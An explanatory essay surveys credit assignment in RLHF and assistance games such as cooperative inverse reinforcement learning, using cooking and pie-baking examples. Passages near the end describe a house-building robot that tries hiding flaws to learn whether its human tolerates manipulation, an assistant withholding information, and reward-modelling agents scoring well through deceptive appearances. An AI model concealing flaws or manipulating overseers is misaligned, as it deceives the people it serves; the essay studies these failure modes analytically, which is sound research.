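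Suppose a language model works out the cost of the Lisbon trip in ten lines. Line 4 adds the hotel tax twice. The other nine lines follow correctly from what came before, but the total is wrong, so the answer scores 0 instead of 1.

Many training methods compare each answer with the average of several attempts at the same prompt. If half of the attempts were right, the average is 0.5, and a wrong answer, which scores 0, has an *advantage* of −0.5. Training applies that −0.5 to every line of the answer, so if only one line in ten was wrong, the nine correct lines also become less likely.

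With enough attempts, much of this unfairness cancels out. Suppose the model makes eight attempts that share the same first three lines. Four of them add the tax twice on line 4 and fail, and the other four get it right. The first three lines then receive four pushes of −0.5 and four of +0.5, which add up to zero, while the bad version of line 4 receives only negative pushes. So a single score per answer can eventually be enough to locate the error, if the attempts have enough in common.

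Long runs make this much harder. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment in language models and finds that giving every token (a word or piece of a word) the same advantage is crude but works for shorter trajectories. A solution to a hard competition problem can run to 30,000 tokens. An agent may take 100 turns or more, and in one software-engineering set-up the average run had about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If the agent makes one wrong tool call at turn 3, the dozens of correct actions that follow get the same penalty. Two runs of that length will rarely pass through the same situations, so little cancels out when they are compared.

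The most direct way to measure what a step contributed is to replace it and compare the results. A researcher can return to the point just before line 4 and finish the answer ten times with the original line and ten times with a different one. If the original line never leads to a correct total and the alternative does so six times, the success rate is 0.6 lower with the original line.

This is easy for a sum on a page. For a booking agent, the researcher would also have to restore the hotel's room availability and everything else the agent can't see. Zhang proves that without restoring all this, or making strong assumptions instead, a researcher may not even be able to tell from a log of text, actions and results whether a step helped or did harm. Restoring a person's state is harder still, because a traveller who has already rejected a hotel can't react to it for the first time again.

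### Labels on steps and spans

The alternative is to ask people about smaller pieces of an answer. *Graph Reasoning Paradigm* (2026) defines an *outcome reward* as one that depends only on the final state, and *process rewards* as scores for each step that add up over the answer. For the ten-line sum, an annotator might give line 4 a score of −1 and the other nine lines +1 each. A process reward model learns to predict such labels and can then score answers that no person has read.

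These scores still have to be combined into a sensible score for the whole answer. The average for the ten lines is 0.8, which is high for a wrong answer, while the minimum is −1. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) treats a chain of reasoning as only as strong as its weakest step. This lets it learn step scores from the correctness of final answers alone, which avoids the expense of labelling every step by hand.

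Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, tested finer labels on two tasks. In the first, they trained GPT-2 to write less toxic text, using an automatic toxicity detector's scores to compute the reward. One version received a single reward for the whole text, and the other received a reward after every sentence. Each sentence's reward was the toxicity of the text before it was added minus the toxicity afterwards. If toxicity rose from 0.1 to 0.7 at the second sentence and stayed there, that sentence would earn −0.6 and the third would earn 0.

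The sentence rewards add up to the whole-text reward, apart from a constant, so the two versions differed mainly in where they placed the reward. The worst toxicity score among four samples averaged 0.192 before training, 0.130 with the whole-text reward and 0.081 with sentence rewards. The sentence version also improved in fewer training steps. This is good evidence that placing the reward near the fault helps, at least for short texts and a small model.

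The second task was to answer questions in a paragraph, and this time people supplied the labels. They marked irrelevant phrases, false sentences and missing information, and a separate reward model learned each type of error. In a test on 200 questions, judges preferred the resulting model's answers on 61, preferred those of ordinary RLHF on 49, and called the rest ties, so the lead could easily be due to chance. The clearer benefit was that the model made fewer false statements and wrote less irrelevant text.

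Marking errors took about six minutes per question, about the same as ranking answers, because annotators had to read only one answer to mark its errors but four to rank them. The detailed judgements were also easier for a reward model to learn. It correctly predicted which of two answers was more complete 71% of the time, but which one people preferred overall only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

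Wu and colleagues found other drawbacks. Annotators rarely agreed on where an error began and ended, though they agreed fairly well on whether a sentence contained one, so the researchers applied the labels to whole sentences or clauses. Someone also has to decide which types of error matter for each new task. The rewards also conflicted with each other. Without the reward for relevance, the model copied long passages from its sources, and its average answer became about three-quarters longer.

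More recent evidence doesn't give a single figure for how much step rewards help. In a survey of the methods, Zhang declines to rank them because the papers' set-ups differ too much. Of the 42 papers the survey examines in full, 32 propose ways to cope with steps whose correctness is hard to check. Zhang also warns that a reward model's score for a step is only a stand-in for the step's real effect until someone checks it against what happens when the run continues.

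*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments. Comparisons covered segments of up to 50 steps, while "descriptive" feedback gave a value to a group of similar single steps. Descriptive feedback generally worked best, though demonstrations beat it in one swimming task. A program computed every label from the true reward, so the result shows that feedback on very short spans can work well if the labels are accurate. People may find it hard to give an accurate value to a single step of a movement.

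Trained step scorers also generalise poorly. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) cites results from ProcessBench, a test for process reward models, in which these scorers do worse than suitably prompted general language models on problems unlike their training data. It therefore takes its step scores from a general-purpose model without further training and adds them to the usual outcome signal. For whole responses, however, Lambert reports that language models acting as judges tend to do worse than trained reward models. Human labels on steps are thus hardest to justify when the model's tasks keep changing.

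Labels on finished answers can improve a later answer while the model is still writing it, though they can't repair the answers already labelled. Lambert notes that a process reward model can guide the writing by dropping lines of reasoning that score badly. But the reward model learns from other people's judgements of other answers, so it can catch a tax counted twice but not a particular traveller's dislike of dawn flights.

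### Why developers accept late judgements

In the 2017 experiments, judging behaviour after it was produced saved a lot of human time. Watching all 50 million steps of an Atari run at 15 steps a second would take about 926 hours, but the contractors needed about five. Their 5,500 comparisons covered at most 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of the run. Christiano and colleagues put the labour at about $36 at the US minimum wage, against $25 for computing, so saving more human time would not have made the experiment much cheaper. In some earlier methods, the agent learned only during episodes in which a human trainer gave live feedback, which Christiano and colleagues judged infeasible for games that take thousands of hours to learn.

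With a separate reward model, the agent also never has to wait for a person. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that runs without labels are still useful, because the agent can practise on them with the reward model in place of a person. InstructGPT, for example, practised on 31,000 prompts this way. Developers can also test the reward model on its own before training a policy against it, and reuse the same comparisons for several training runs.

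Reusing comparisons matters because they are expensive to collect. According to Lambert, a serious collection effort costs hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars, and a typical contract delivers comparisons in weekly batches over about six weeks. This schedule suits recorded answers, which annotators can judge in any order and at any time.

However, comparisons go out of date, so people have to keep making them throughout training. A reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to what people have judged, and the policy's behaviour changes as it learns. When Christiano and colleagues used only comparisons from the start of training, one Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and its rallies repeated the same movements endlessly. Lambert likewise advises collecting comparisons of responses from the model being trained or a closely related one.

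## A human and a robot cooking in alternate turns

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) describes a game in which a human and a robot cook together. The human isn't allowed to name the dish she wants, so the robot has to learn it from what she does while they cook. This rule represents the difficulty people have in specifying what they want. In RLHF, by contrast, the people who compare recordings take no part in the task they are judging.

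At each step, the human and the robot each prepare one unit of an ingredient or do nothing. They share a reward of 1 if they make the right meal and 0 otherwise. Both moves formally belong to the same step, but the planning method lets the human's choice depend on the robot's, so in effect they alternate and the robot goes first. The human signals while the robot is still working, and she has moves left to respond to what it does next, whereas in the office-supplies game she finished before the robot made anything that counted.

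### One meal, move by move

A sandwich takes one unit of meat and two of bread. Tomato soup takes one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. Suppose the pair have two steps, so four moves in all, and the robot starts out thinking soup and sandwich equally likely. They can play like this:

| Move | If she wants soup | If she wants a sandwich |
|---|---|---|
| Robot, step 1 | Makes meat; its belief in soup is 0.5 | Makes meat; its belief in soup is 0.5 |
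| Human, step 1 | Makes tomatoes; the belief rises to 1 | Does nothing; the belief falls to 0 |
| Robot, step 2 | Makes tomatoes | Makes bread |
| Human, step 2 | Makes bread | Makes bread |

Meat is a safe first ingredient because both recipes need it. Only soup needs tomatoes, so if the human makes them, the robot can tell that she wants soup. When she wants a sandwich, she does nothing, which is surprising because she could have made bread. But soup needs bread too, so making it wouldn't show which recipe she wants. Malik and colleagues explain her waiting as pure signalling. The robot knows that she would have made tomatoes if she wanted soup, so it can infer from her inaction that she wants a sandwich.

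Ordinary IRL assumes that the human acts as if she were alone. She then picks at random among the ingredients her recipe needs, which are all three for soup and only meat and bread for a sandwich. If she picks bread, the robot's probability that she wants soup falls to (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/2) = 0.4, so it plans for a sandwich. If she wanted soup, it can't be finished, because it still needs two units of tomatoes and she has only one move left.

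In this small game, though, the robot does not need the signal. It could make meat and then bread every time, since both recipes contain both, and let the human add either two tomatoes or a second bread. A human who knows the robot's plan can always finish the meal. Some of CIRL's advantage over IRL therefore comes from the human adapting her moves to the robot's, regardless of what the robot learns from them.

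Malik and colleagues compared the two approaches with three ingredients and various numbers of recipes. The optimal CIRL pair always made the right meal, while the IRL pair failed up to half the time. For four recipes, they also paired each kind of robot with each kind of human, some of whom made random mistakes. The table shows how often each pair made the right meal:

| How the human actually behaves | Robot expects a teacher | Robot expects an error-prone teacher | Robot expects someone acting alone | Robot expects someone error-prone acting alone |
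|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Teaches, with mistakes | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Acts as if alone | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Acts as if alone, with mistakes | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

The human's behaviour affected the results far more than the robot's expectations did. A robot that expected no teaching still got every meal right with a human who taught without mistakes, but no robot got more than 74% of meals right with a human who ignored it.

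How the robot interprets the human's actions matters more when there is a job only the robot can do. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier cooking game in which only the robot can purée tomatoes or toast bread. Soup needs puréed tomatoes and no spinach, while salad needs chopped tomatoes and chopped spinach. The human wants soup, but the robot starts out believing that she wants salad. On the second turn she does nothing. She makes the same moves with two kinds of robot. One expects her to act as though it already knew the recipe, and it fails to work out that she wants soup. The other expects her to teach it, so it reasons that she would have added spinach if she wanted salad, and they finish the soup.

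Fisac and colleagues call a robot that expects pedagogic behaviour *pragmatic*. The term comes from the study of language. For example, a listener who hears that some of the guests have arrived will usually infer that others haven't, since the speaker could have said "all".

### A pilot study with twelve people

Malik and colleagues also tried the game on 12 participants, each of whom cooked with both a CIRL robot and an IRL robot on a screen. Each meal had two steps, and there were between two and five possible recipes. With two to four recipes, the robots did about equally well. With five, the CIRL robot succeeded significantly more often. Ten of the 12 participants preferred it, and one said he felt more "understood" by it.

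This result contrasts with Milli and Dragan's grid data, in which the robot gained no advantage from expecting the human to teach. But the cooking study's sample was tiny and mostly technical, and the researchers told participants that one robot was a "student" and the other an "observer", which may have affected their ratings. Many participants said they behaved much the same with both. Malik and colleagues also suspect that teaching is easier in a two-step task than it would be in a long one.

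### Planning without listing every rule

In the first method for solving CIRL games, a coordinator chooses a rule that maps each value of θ to a human action. This was too slow even for this small kitchen. With four ingredients and the option of doing nothing, the human has five actions. If there are ten recipes, a rule assigns one of these actions to each recipe, so there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 possible rules for each robot action.

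Malik and colleagues avoid this search by changing the Bellman update, which calculates a situation's value as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The planner works backwards from the last step, storing conditional plans for the robot, such as "make meat, then make tomatoes if she made tomatoes and bread if she did anything else".

Once the planner has fixed the robot's plan, it can work out the human's best move for each recipe separately. Her best move when she wants soup doesn't depend on what she would do if she wanted a sandwich, because the plan determines how the robot will respond to every move. For each plan and each state of the kitchen, the planner therefore compares five actions for each of ten recipes, or 50 options instead of nearly ten million rules. The best rule combines the best action for each recipe.

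In symbols, suppose the robot's plan σ is to take action aᴿ now and then follow the plan v(aᴴ) after seeing the human's action aᴴ. If x is the state of the kitchen, the plan's value to a human with goal θ is

V_σ(x, θ) = R(x; θ) + γ max over aᴴ of Σ T(x′ | x, aᴴ, aᴿ) V_v(aᴴ)(x′, θ),

where the sum runs over the possible next states x′. The robot doesn't know θ, so it weights these values by its belief and picks the plan with the highest average. Malik and colleagues prove that the shortcut still finds an optimal solution.

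With two ingredients and three recipes, the old method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11. With four recipes, the old method used up the computer's 16 gigabytes of memory, while the new one handled six recipes in 0.31 seconds. Extra ingredients still required much more computation because they increase the number of robot plans. If both players have five actions, there are five plans for the last step and 5 × 5⁵ = 15,625 for the last two, since the robot needs a response to each of the human's five moves. For larger games, Malik and colleagues built the same shortcut into approximate planners, which don't examine every plan.

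### A human who makes mistakes

With this update, the planner also doesn't have to assume that the human always picks her best action. It already has the value Q of each of her actions under the robot's plan, so it can replace the maximum in the formula with an average over her possible actions, as long as their probabilities depend on those values. A common choice is the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ). A higher β, like a higher λ in the grid experiment, means a more rational human.

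In the two-recipe game, a robot could make tomatoes after the human makes tomatoes, and bread after anything else. To get soup, she must then make tomatoes on her first turn. To get a sandwich, she can make bread or do nothing on that turn. If a success counts as 1, a failure counts as 0, and she makes no mistakes in her last move, seeing tomatoes raises the robot's belief in soup from 0.5 to 0.997 at β = 5. At β = 1, it rises only to 0.78, because someone who wanted a sandwich might have made tomatoes by mistake. The robot therefore has more reason to keep watching what she does when β = 1.

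Fisac and colleagues measured the effect of such mistakes using four recipes. When the human was perfectly rational, the CIRL pair succeeded every time and the IRL pair 71% of the time. At β = 5 the figures were 97% and 46%, and at β = 1 they were 29% and 24%. Teaching therefore helps most when the human is fairly reliable, and both pairs usually fail when her choices are mostly noise.

### Taking ignorance for preference

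Critics on an online alignment forum made the more basic objection that a robot that assumes its human plays optimally will mistake her limitations for preferences. In one example, a human wants to solve a puzzle but can't do it without a hint, which the robot could give for a small penalty. The robot expects anyone who wanted the solution to find it, so when she gives up, it concludes that she didn't want it and doesn't give the hint.

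Allowing for random mistakes doesn't fix this. Suppose that solving the puzzle gives a reward of 10 if she wants to solve it and 0 if she doesn't, that giving the hint reduces the reward by 1, and that the robot initially thinks there is a 50% chance she wants to solve it. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, if she wanted to solve it, the probability that she would give up by mistake is only about 0.000045. After she gives up, the robot puts the chance that she wanted to solve it at about 1 in 11,000, so the hint doesn't seem worth giving.

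The model computes the value of each action as if she knew everything about the puzzle. Writing down the solution is worth 10 and giving up is worth 0, both before and after the hint. Any model in which her choice depends only on these values therefore predicts the same behaviour in both cases, even though she can't solve the puzzle without the hint. A designer could get around this by making the rules of the game forbid solving the puzzle before the hint. The robot would then learn nothing about what she wants from seeing her give up, and at even odds the hint would be worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. But the designer would have to know in advance where she will get stuck.

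The critics' manipulation example is worse. A robot builds houses, 80% of which are flawless, and it can either leave any flaws visible or hide them. The human then approves the house or has it torn down. A demolished house is worth 0, and an openly built house that she approves is worth 10. An approved house built with concealment is worth 11 if she likes being manipulated and −100 if she doesn't.

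With even odds between these two possibilities, a CIRL robot expects 8 from an open house and 5.5 from concealment, since it assumes that a human who minded would reject the house. If it had only one house to build, it would build it openly. With three or more, it gains by trying concealment once to find out what she likes. The expected total for three houses is then 5.5 + 9.5 + 9.5 = 24.5, against 24 for building all of them openly. The real human doesn't notice the concealment and approves, so the robot concludes that she enjoys concealment.

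The Boltzmann model strengthens this conclusion because it treats mistakes that lose a lot of reward as extremely unlikely. At β = 1, the chance that someone who disliked manipulation would accept a loss of 100 is about e⁻¹⁰⁰. Even if the robot expects the human to act at random 10% of the time, a single approval makes it 95% sure that she doesn't dislike manipulation. This fast update works because the human has full information. If some flaws are hidden from her, the robot needs a model in which she can't see them, so that her approval reveals nothing about her attitude to them. The relaxed model answers the objection when people make random errors, but fails when they don't know something or someone deceives them.

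*Biased reward-learning in CIRL* considers a robot whose first action can change what the human goes on to pursue, for example through propaganda or drugs. Such a robot may in practice choose whichever goal is easier to satisfy. A commenter replied that CIRL may not be able to represent such an action, because the state that both players see leaves out the human's mind. The post also objects to the assumption that the human knows her own values. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) drop that assumption in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*. In their model, the human learns what she likes by trying options, while the robot sees what she picks but not how much she enjoyed it. They found that the humans who do best alone aren't always the ones who do best with a robot, since it can help to make choices that show the robot what they have learned.

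*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) studies games in which the players don't see everything, and finds that even a well-meaning assistant can have a reason to withhold information. If a Boltzmann-rational human makes more mistakes when she has all the facts, the assistant may hide some facts to make her decision easier. For example, a travel assistant might show only three of 30 hotels. The traveller may choose better from the short list, but she can't object to how the assistant made it.

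More observation won't necessarily help the robot tell a preference from a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that when an agent's degree of rationality is unknown, its behaviour isn't enough to determine what it wants, even across many environments. A woman who approves a badly built house might like concealment, or she might hate it and be easy to fool. Choosing the simpler explanation doesn't solve the problem either, so someone has to add assumptions about how people make mistakes.

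Milli and Dragan prove with a small example that a more accurate model of behaviour can lead to worse guesses about goals. In a kitchen version of their example, three people want soup, and two of them make tomatoes while one makes bread. Six others want a sandwich, and two of them make bread while four do nothing. Model A has these proportions right, while model B wrongly expects people who want a sandwich to make bread two-thirds of the time. Suppose a robot starts by treating the two goals as equally likely, then sees someone make bread. Under A it still considers them equally likely, but under B it considers a sandwich twice as likely as soup. Two of the three people who made bread did want a sandwich, so B gives the better guess. B's error happens to offset the robot's mistaken starting odds, so improving one part of the robot's model can make the whole model worse.

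### Understanding each other without a prior agreement

Two perfectly rational players can also misunderstand each other. In the two-recipe game, a human who wants a sandwich could signal it by making bread instead of doing nothing. The robot would add the second bread, and the meal would turn out just as well. But if the robot expected her to do nothing for a sandwich and make tomatoes for soup, it could not explain the bread under either recipe.

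Fisac and colleagues look for a pair of strategies in which the human chooses her actions knowing how the robot will interpret them, and the robot interprets them knowing how she chooses. There can be several such pairs. The researchers suggest that people settle on *focal points*, options that stand out to both sides without discussion, and that robots will have to account for this habit.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, by Lazarski and Fisac, identifies games in which the players can find a shared code by starting from how the human would act alone. In their example, a human and a robot have stacked two blocks and each has one more to place. A wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

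A human who acted as if she were alone would always place her block at the side for the wide shape, but for the tall one she would choose either position with equal probability. If a literal robot initially assigns probability b to the wide shape, a block at the side raises that probability to 2b/(1 + b). When b = 0.2, it rises only to 1/3, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. If she puts her block on top instead, the wide shape becomes impossible. Whenever b is below 1/3, she can't get the wide shape. Lazarski and Fisac call such a robot incorrigible, meaning here that no move by the human can correct it.

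Now suppose she expects this literal robot and allows for the chance that it makes a mistake. At b = 0.2 and a robot β of 1, the robot would respond to a side block with another side block 34% of the time, but to a top block with another top block only 12% of the time. If she wants the tall shape, she should put her block on top, since the robot is then more likely to finish it correctly. If she wants the wide shape, the side is still best. Each shape now has its own signal, and a robot that works this out can build the right one whatever its starting belief.

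The method uses one round of this reasoning, and Lazarski and Fisac prove that the result is optimal if each goal has its own signal and sending it doesn't reduce the reward. The block game meets both conditions, but the office-supplies game doesn't, because a human with θ = 0.49 gives up 0.02 of reward to ask for a mixture. Cooking would fail the first condition if there were five recipes, because a cook with three ingredients and the option of doing nothing has only four signals for her first move. She would need a second move to distinguish all five, and the robot would have to wait for it or guess.

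The code also depends on her noticing small differences in value. With a β of 10 instead of 1, the robot makes so few mistakes that the better move for the tall shape is worth only about 0.0025 more than the other, out of a possible 2. A perfectly rational human would still choose the better move, but most people would probably place the block wherever they liked. Lazarski and Fisac tested the method only on modelled humans.

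The pragmatic robot gives the human more control if she knows the code it expects, but it does badly if she doesn't use that code. Suppose again that b = 0.2, that people really do want the wide shape 20% of the time, and that they act as if they were alone. The literal robot always builds the tall shape, so it is right 80% of the time. The pragmatic robot is right about everyone who wants the wide shape but misreads half of those who want the tall one, so it is right 60% of the time overall.

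Players who don't start with a shared code can develop one over many rounds, as in the repeated signal-and-response games of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues. In the kitchen, the assistant keeps a separate record of what has worked after each signal, such as tomatoes or bread. The human uses what she has wanted so far to work out a good code for both of them, then follows her half of it. She rarely changes the code, so that the assistant has time to catch up.

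Over T rounds, this method's total reward falls short of 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best fixed code's total by an amount that grows roughly as T^(3/4). Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the shortfall over 10,000 rounds is 1,000 points, or 0.1 per round, when each round's reward is at most 1. If the players agree on a codebook beforehand, the human can communicate each new code through a short series of actions, so the assistant doesn't have to discover it by trial and error. The shortfall then grows roughly as T^(1/2), which gives 100 points over the same 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round. No method can improve on the T^(1/2) rate by more than logarithmic factors, but it is not known whether players can reach it without a codebook.

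The 63% limit comes from the difficulty of choosing the code. With five signals, the human can prompt at most five different responses, however many things they might want. Each response added to the code satisfies fewer additional wants than the one before. Efficient methods for problems of this kind can guarantee only about 63% of the best possible result.

Under this method, the human has to plan for both players, while the assistant needs to know only its own actions and the rewards it has seen. If each round counts as a trajectory, what the human teaches in one round helps only in later ones, because the assistant has already given its only response in that round. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open how to extend their guarantees to longer interactions in which the human wants the same thing throughout, as she does while cooking a meal.

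## A robot that starts work before the human has answered

The cooking robots could always watch the human because she was in the kitchen with them. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) describes a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice while she is still at the office. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry, and the robot can't ask her until she gets home. All three pies have the same crust, so the robot can make the crust now, ask about the filling when she arrives, and then finish the pie.

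Rohin Shah, the paper's first author, used this example on the podcast TalkRL to contrast two designs. In *reward learning*, one module infers what the human wants and another acts on that conclusion. In *assistance*, a single policy does both. The assistive robot tries to learn about Alice's θ only when that would help it earn more reward later. This version treats Alice as part of the environment, with a fixed way of behaving, whereas CIRL looks for the best strategies for both players.

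*Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* describes an extreme form of reward learning that alignment researchers once discussed. Developers would apply IRL to a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, and then train an AI to maximise the resulting reward function. The AI would finish learning about people before it did anything for them.

### The pie, with and without waiting

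Suppose the crust takes 40 minutes, filling and baking take another 60, and Alice gets home after 60 minutes. The right pie is worth 10 points and the wrong one 0, and each minute that Alice waits at home subtracts 0.05 points. The robot works on one pie at a time, and using ingredients doesn't lower the score.

| What the robot does | When the pie is ready | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses a flavour and never asks | 40 minutes after Alice gets home | 10/3 − 2 = 1.33 |
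| Waits for Alice, asks, then starts | 100 minutes after | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| Makes the crust, asks, then adds the filling | 60 minutes after | 10 − 3 = 7 |

The best plan is to make the crust, ask the human, and then choose the filling based on the answer. A reward learner can guess or wait, but it can't follow this plan because its acting module has no way to ask a question.

People often suggested to Shah and colleagues that the two modules could take turns, with ten steps of learning followed by ten of acting. Shah said this doesn't work because the modules still don't plan together. In the pie example, the acting module would plan as if no more answers were coming. It would make the crust and then, at minute 40, start adding apples. If Alice wants apple, she gets her pie early, which scores 8 points. If she wants another flavour, the robot has to start again, which scores 5. The average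 is 6, which is better than waiting but worse than stopping after the crust.

Starting early can be worthwhile even when the pies have no steps in common. Suppose each flavour needs its own crust, and wasting a crust loses *c* points. A robot that guesses has a one-in-three chance of saving 40 minutes, worth 2 points, and a two-in-three chance of losing *c*, so it should guess if *c* is less than 1. While waiting for the traveller to reply, a booking assistant could likewise hold a seat that it can cancel for free, but it should not pay for one.

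Javdani (2017) argues in a doctoral thesis that a machine can often do useful work while it is still uncertain. The thesis criticises methods that treat hidden facts as known, and offers one that reduces uncertainty just enough to make a decision.

### Useful questions, and help without questions

Shah also described a household robot that tries to learn all of θ. It asks Alice when she likes to have dinner, what colour she would paint her house, and where she would want to hide if aliens invaded from Mars. Each answer gives the robot information about her preferences. If the robot chooses questions only by how much they reduce its uncertainty about θ, it values any question with two equally likely answers at one bit, whether the question is about dinner or aliens.

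An assistive robot also considers whether it will ever use the answer. Suppose knowing Alice's preferred hiding place would be worth 100 points if Martians landed, and the chance of a landing this year is one in a million. The answer then has an expected value of 0.0001 points. If each question uses up 0.1 points' worth of Alice's patience, the robot should ask only if a landing becomes likely. Even if a designer gave a reward learner a forecast of which topics will come up, the learner would still have to ask about them before starting work, including many that never matter.

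Sometimes the robot doesn't need to ask. In another of Shah's examples, it is loading the dishwasher when it sees Alice collecting ingredients for a pie, so it fetches the mixing bowl and the egg beater. The assistive robot uses what it sees to help with the pie she is making now, whereas a robot that used ordinary IRL would watch her bake from start to finish and help only the next time.

### When the two designs are equivalent

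Shah and colleagues prove that reward learning in which the robot can ask questions is equivalent to a restricted form of assistance, which they call *two-phase communicative* assistance. It is two-phase because all the communication comes before any of the work, and communicative because the human's actions only convey information.

The reason is that once the questions are over, the robot will learn nothing more about θ. Let b(θ) be its belief at that point, and let V(π; θ) be the expected total reward of a plan π when the human's reward parameters are θ. The robot should choose the plan with the highest value of

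Σ b(θ) V(π; θ).

Because total reward is a sum, averaging the totals gives the same result as averaging the rewards at each step and then adding the averages. The learning module can therefore pass a single averaged reward function to the acting module without any loss.

This no longer works if Alice can answer partway through, because the best plan then depends on her answer. In the pie example, the averaged reward is 3.33 for every flavour, so the acting module gains nothing by stopping after the crust. The office-supplies game has two phases but fails the other condition, because the human's own paperclips and staples earn reward as well as sending a signal.

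A separate communication phase can still be worthwhile when the human has a lot to say at once. In the codebook method of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, if the human and robot have five actions each and interact for 10,000 rounds, the human uses about six rounds to announce that a new code is coming and five to spell it out. Losing these rounds matters little if new codes are rare.

On TalkRL, Shah distinguished between how developers train a system and what the system does once trained. Shah's criticism of reward learning concerns the trained system's behaviour, not RLHF as a training method. Developers could use human feedback to train either a policy that starts on the crust and asks about the filling later, or one that guesses a flavour. The paper compares ideal agents and does not specify how to build them.

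Such robots are hard to build. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* notes that planning over beliefs is still too slow to do while the robot works, even with an exponential saving over the original method. *Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) used approximation to produce some of the behaviour. In simple games, its robots learned to query the human without ever seeing the reward, and using them worked better than leaving an imperfect human to work alone.

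### Assistants that follow and then leave

In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) trained two neural networks together instead of planning over beliefs. One network controlled a *principal*, which stood in for a human, and the other controlled an *assistant*. Both moved around a five-by-five grid with ten objects of two kinds. They shared a point for each object of the right kind they collected and lost one for each of the wrong kind. Only the principal knew which kind was right, and the two could communicate only by moving.

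Each episode lasted ten steps, and the right kind of object could change from one episode to the next. The researchers updated the weights only between episodes, so within an episode the assistant had to rely on its memory of what the principal had done. With memory, the pair averaged 4.6 points, compared with 4.0 for a principal trained to work alone. Without memory, the assistant moved around the grid but never collected an object.

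In another experiment, each player could see only the squares next to its own. The assistant learned to stay beside the principal until one of the principal's moves revealed the right kind of object, then leave and collect those objects by itself. The pair averaged 4.7 points, 1.9 of them from the assistant. The assistant learned to follow without being programmed to, because following gave it information it could use in the remaining steps.

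The principal communicated less when the penalty for moving was high. With a penalty of 0.4 points per move, a principal working alone averaged 1.2 points. With an assistant, the pair averaged 3.6, and the assistant earned 3.2 of those. An assistant that knew the right kind from the start raised the total only to 4.0. *Training an Interactive Helper* (2019) reports a similar experiment, in which the principal's actions fell from 29.48 per episode to 3.98 once it had a helper, while the reward rose from 5.99 to 9.29 out of a possible 10. If the first object to appear was good, the principal collected it. If it was bad, the principal stayed still, and the helper inferred from this that the other kind was good.

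Woodward and colleagues also got the assistant to ask questions. They told it the answer in half of the episodes, so that the principal couldn't be sure the assistant needed help. When the assistant didn't know whether to collect an object, it moved into the principal's view. The principal then approached until it could see the object, and took one more step towards it only if the assistant should collect it.

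Ten people then took the principal's place in a version where the assistant received the game as an image. They averaged 4.2 points with the assistant and 3.8 without it. In 12% of games, the assistant collected only the wrong kind of fruit, even though the human could still move. The average in the other games was 4.7, about the same as for two trained networks, so the main problem was that the assistant sometimes misjudged which fruit the person wanted.

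Part of the reason may be that the networks had learned habits that people don't share. In the experiment with limited vision, for example, each pair tended to start in the same direction every time, but the direction differed between pairs. Woodward and colleagues suggest training each assistant with many different partners.

### Where the human's input enters

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* represents CIRL and reward modelling as networks of arrows, which show what affects what. In simplified form, the human's input takes these routes:

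- CIRL: θ → human's action → robot's next action → reward
- Reward modelling: θ → human's judgement → reward model → reward

In CIRL, another arrow runs directly from θ to the reward, so what the human wants determines the score whether or not she communicates it. In reward modelling, her judgement helps determine the score, but the policy doesn't receive that judgement during the task.

The machine's behaviour also affects the human's judgement, so a reward-modelling agent can score well either by doing what she wants or by doing something that only looks good to her. In CIRL, no arrow leads into θ, so fooling her can't change the score. *AssistanceZero* (2025) therefore argues that assistance games remove incentives for deception. But the robot can still be wrong about how she behaves, as the house-building robot was when it took her approval as proof that she enjoyed concealment.

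A designer can combine the two routes by letting the human's judgement influence the machine's next action. In a chat assistant, this happens whenever it reads a user's objection before writing its next reply, even if it was trained only on comparisons of finished replies.

### Changing when the answer arrives

In a *delayed-specification* game, the robot can learn nothing about θ until a set time, when it learns θ exactly. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) study such games in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, where the agent starts with an imperfect stand-in for its true objective. They show that the agent should balance the reward from this stand-in against its ability to achieve a range of goals once it learns its true objective.

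The pie is a game of this kind if Alice can't answer before minute 60. For each flavour, the robot works out the best it could still do after hearing the answer, and then takes the average:

- With only the crust made, it can get 7 for any flavour, so the average is 7.
- With an apple pie under way, it can get 8 for apple and 5 for the others, so the average is 6.
- With nothing made, it can get 5 for any flavour, so the average is 5.

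The acting module in reward learning does these operations in the opposite order. It averages over flavours first and then selects the best plan, so it assigns no value to keeping its options open.

The designer decides when the answer arrives, and this decision affects how useful an early start looks:

| When Alice answers | Robot that asks before starting | Robot that makes the crust first |
|---|---|---|
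| Minute 0, by phone | 8 | 8 |
| Minute 40, by phone | 6 | 8 |
| Minute 60, at home | 5 | 7 |

If the designer assumes that Alice always answers immediately, the two robots do equally well, so a test based on that assumption would show no benefit from starting early. The robot that makes the crust first doesn't need to know the flavour until minute 40, so getting her answer sooner doesn't help it.

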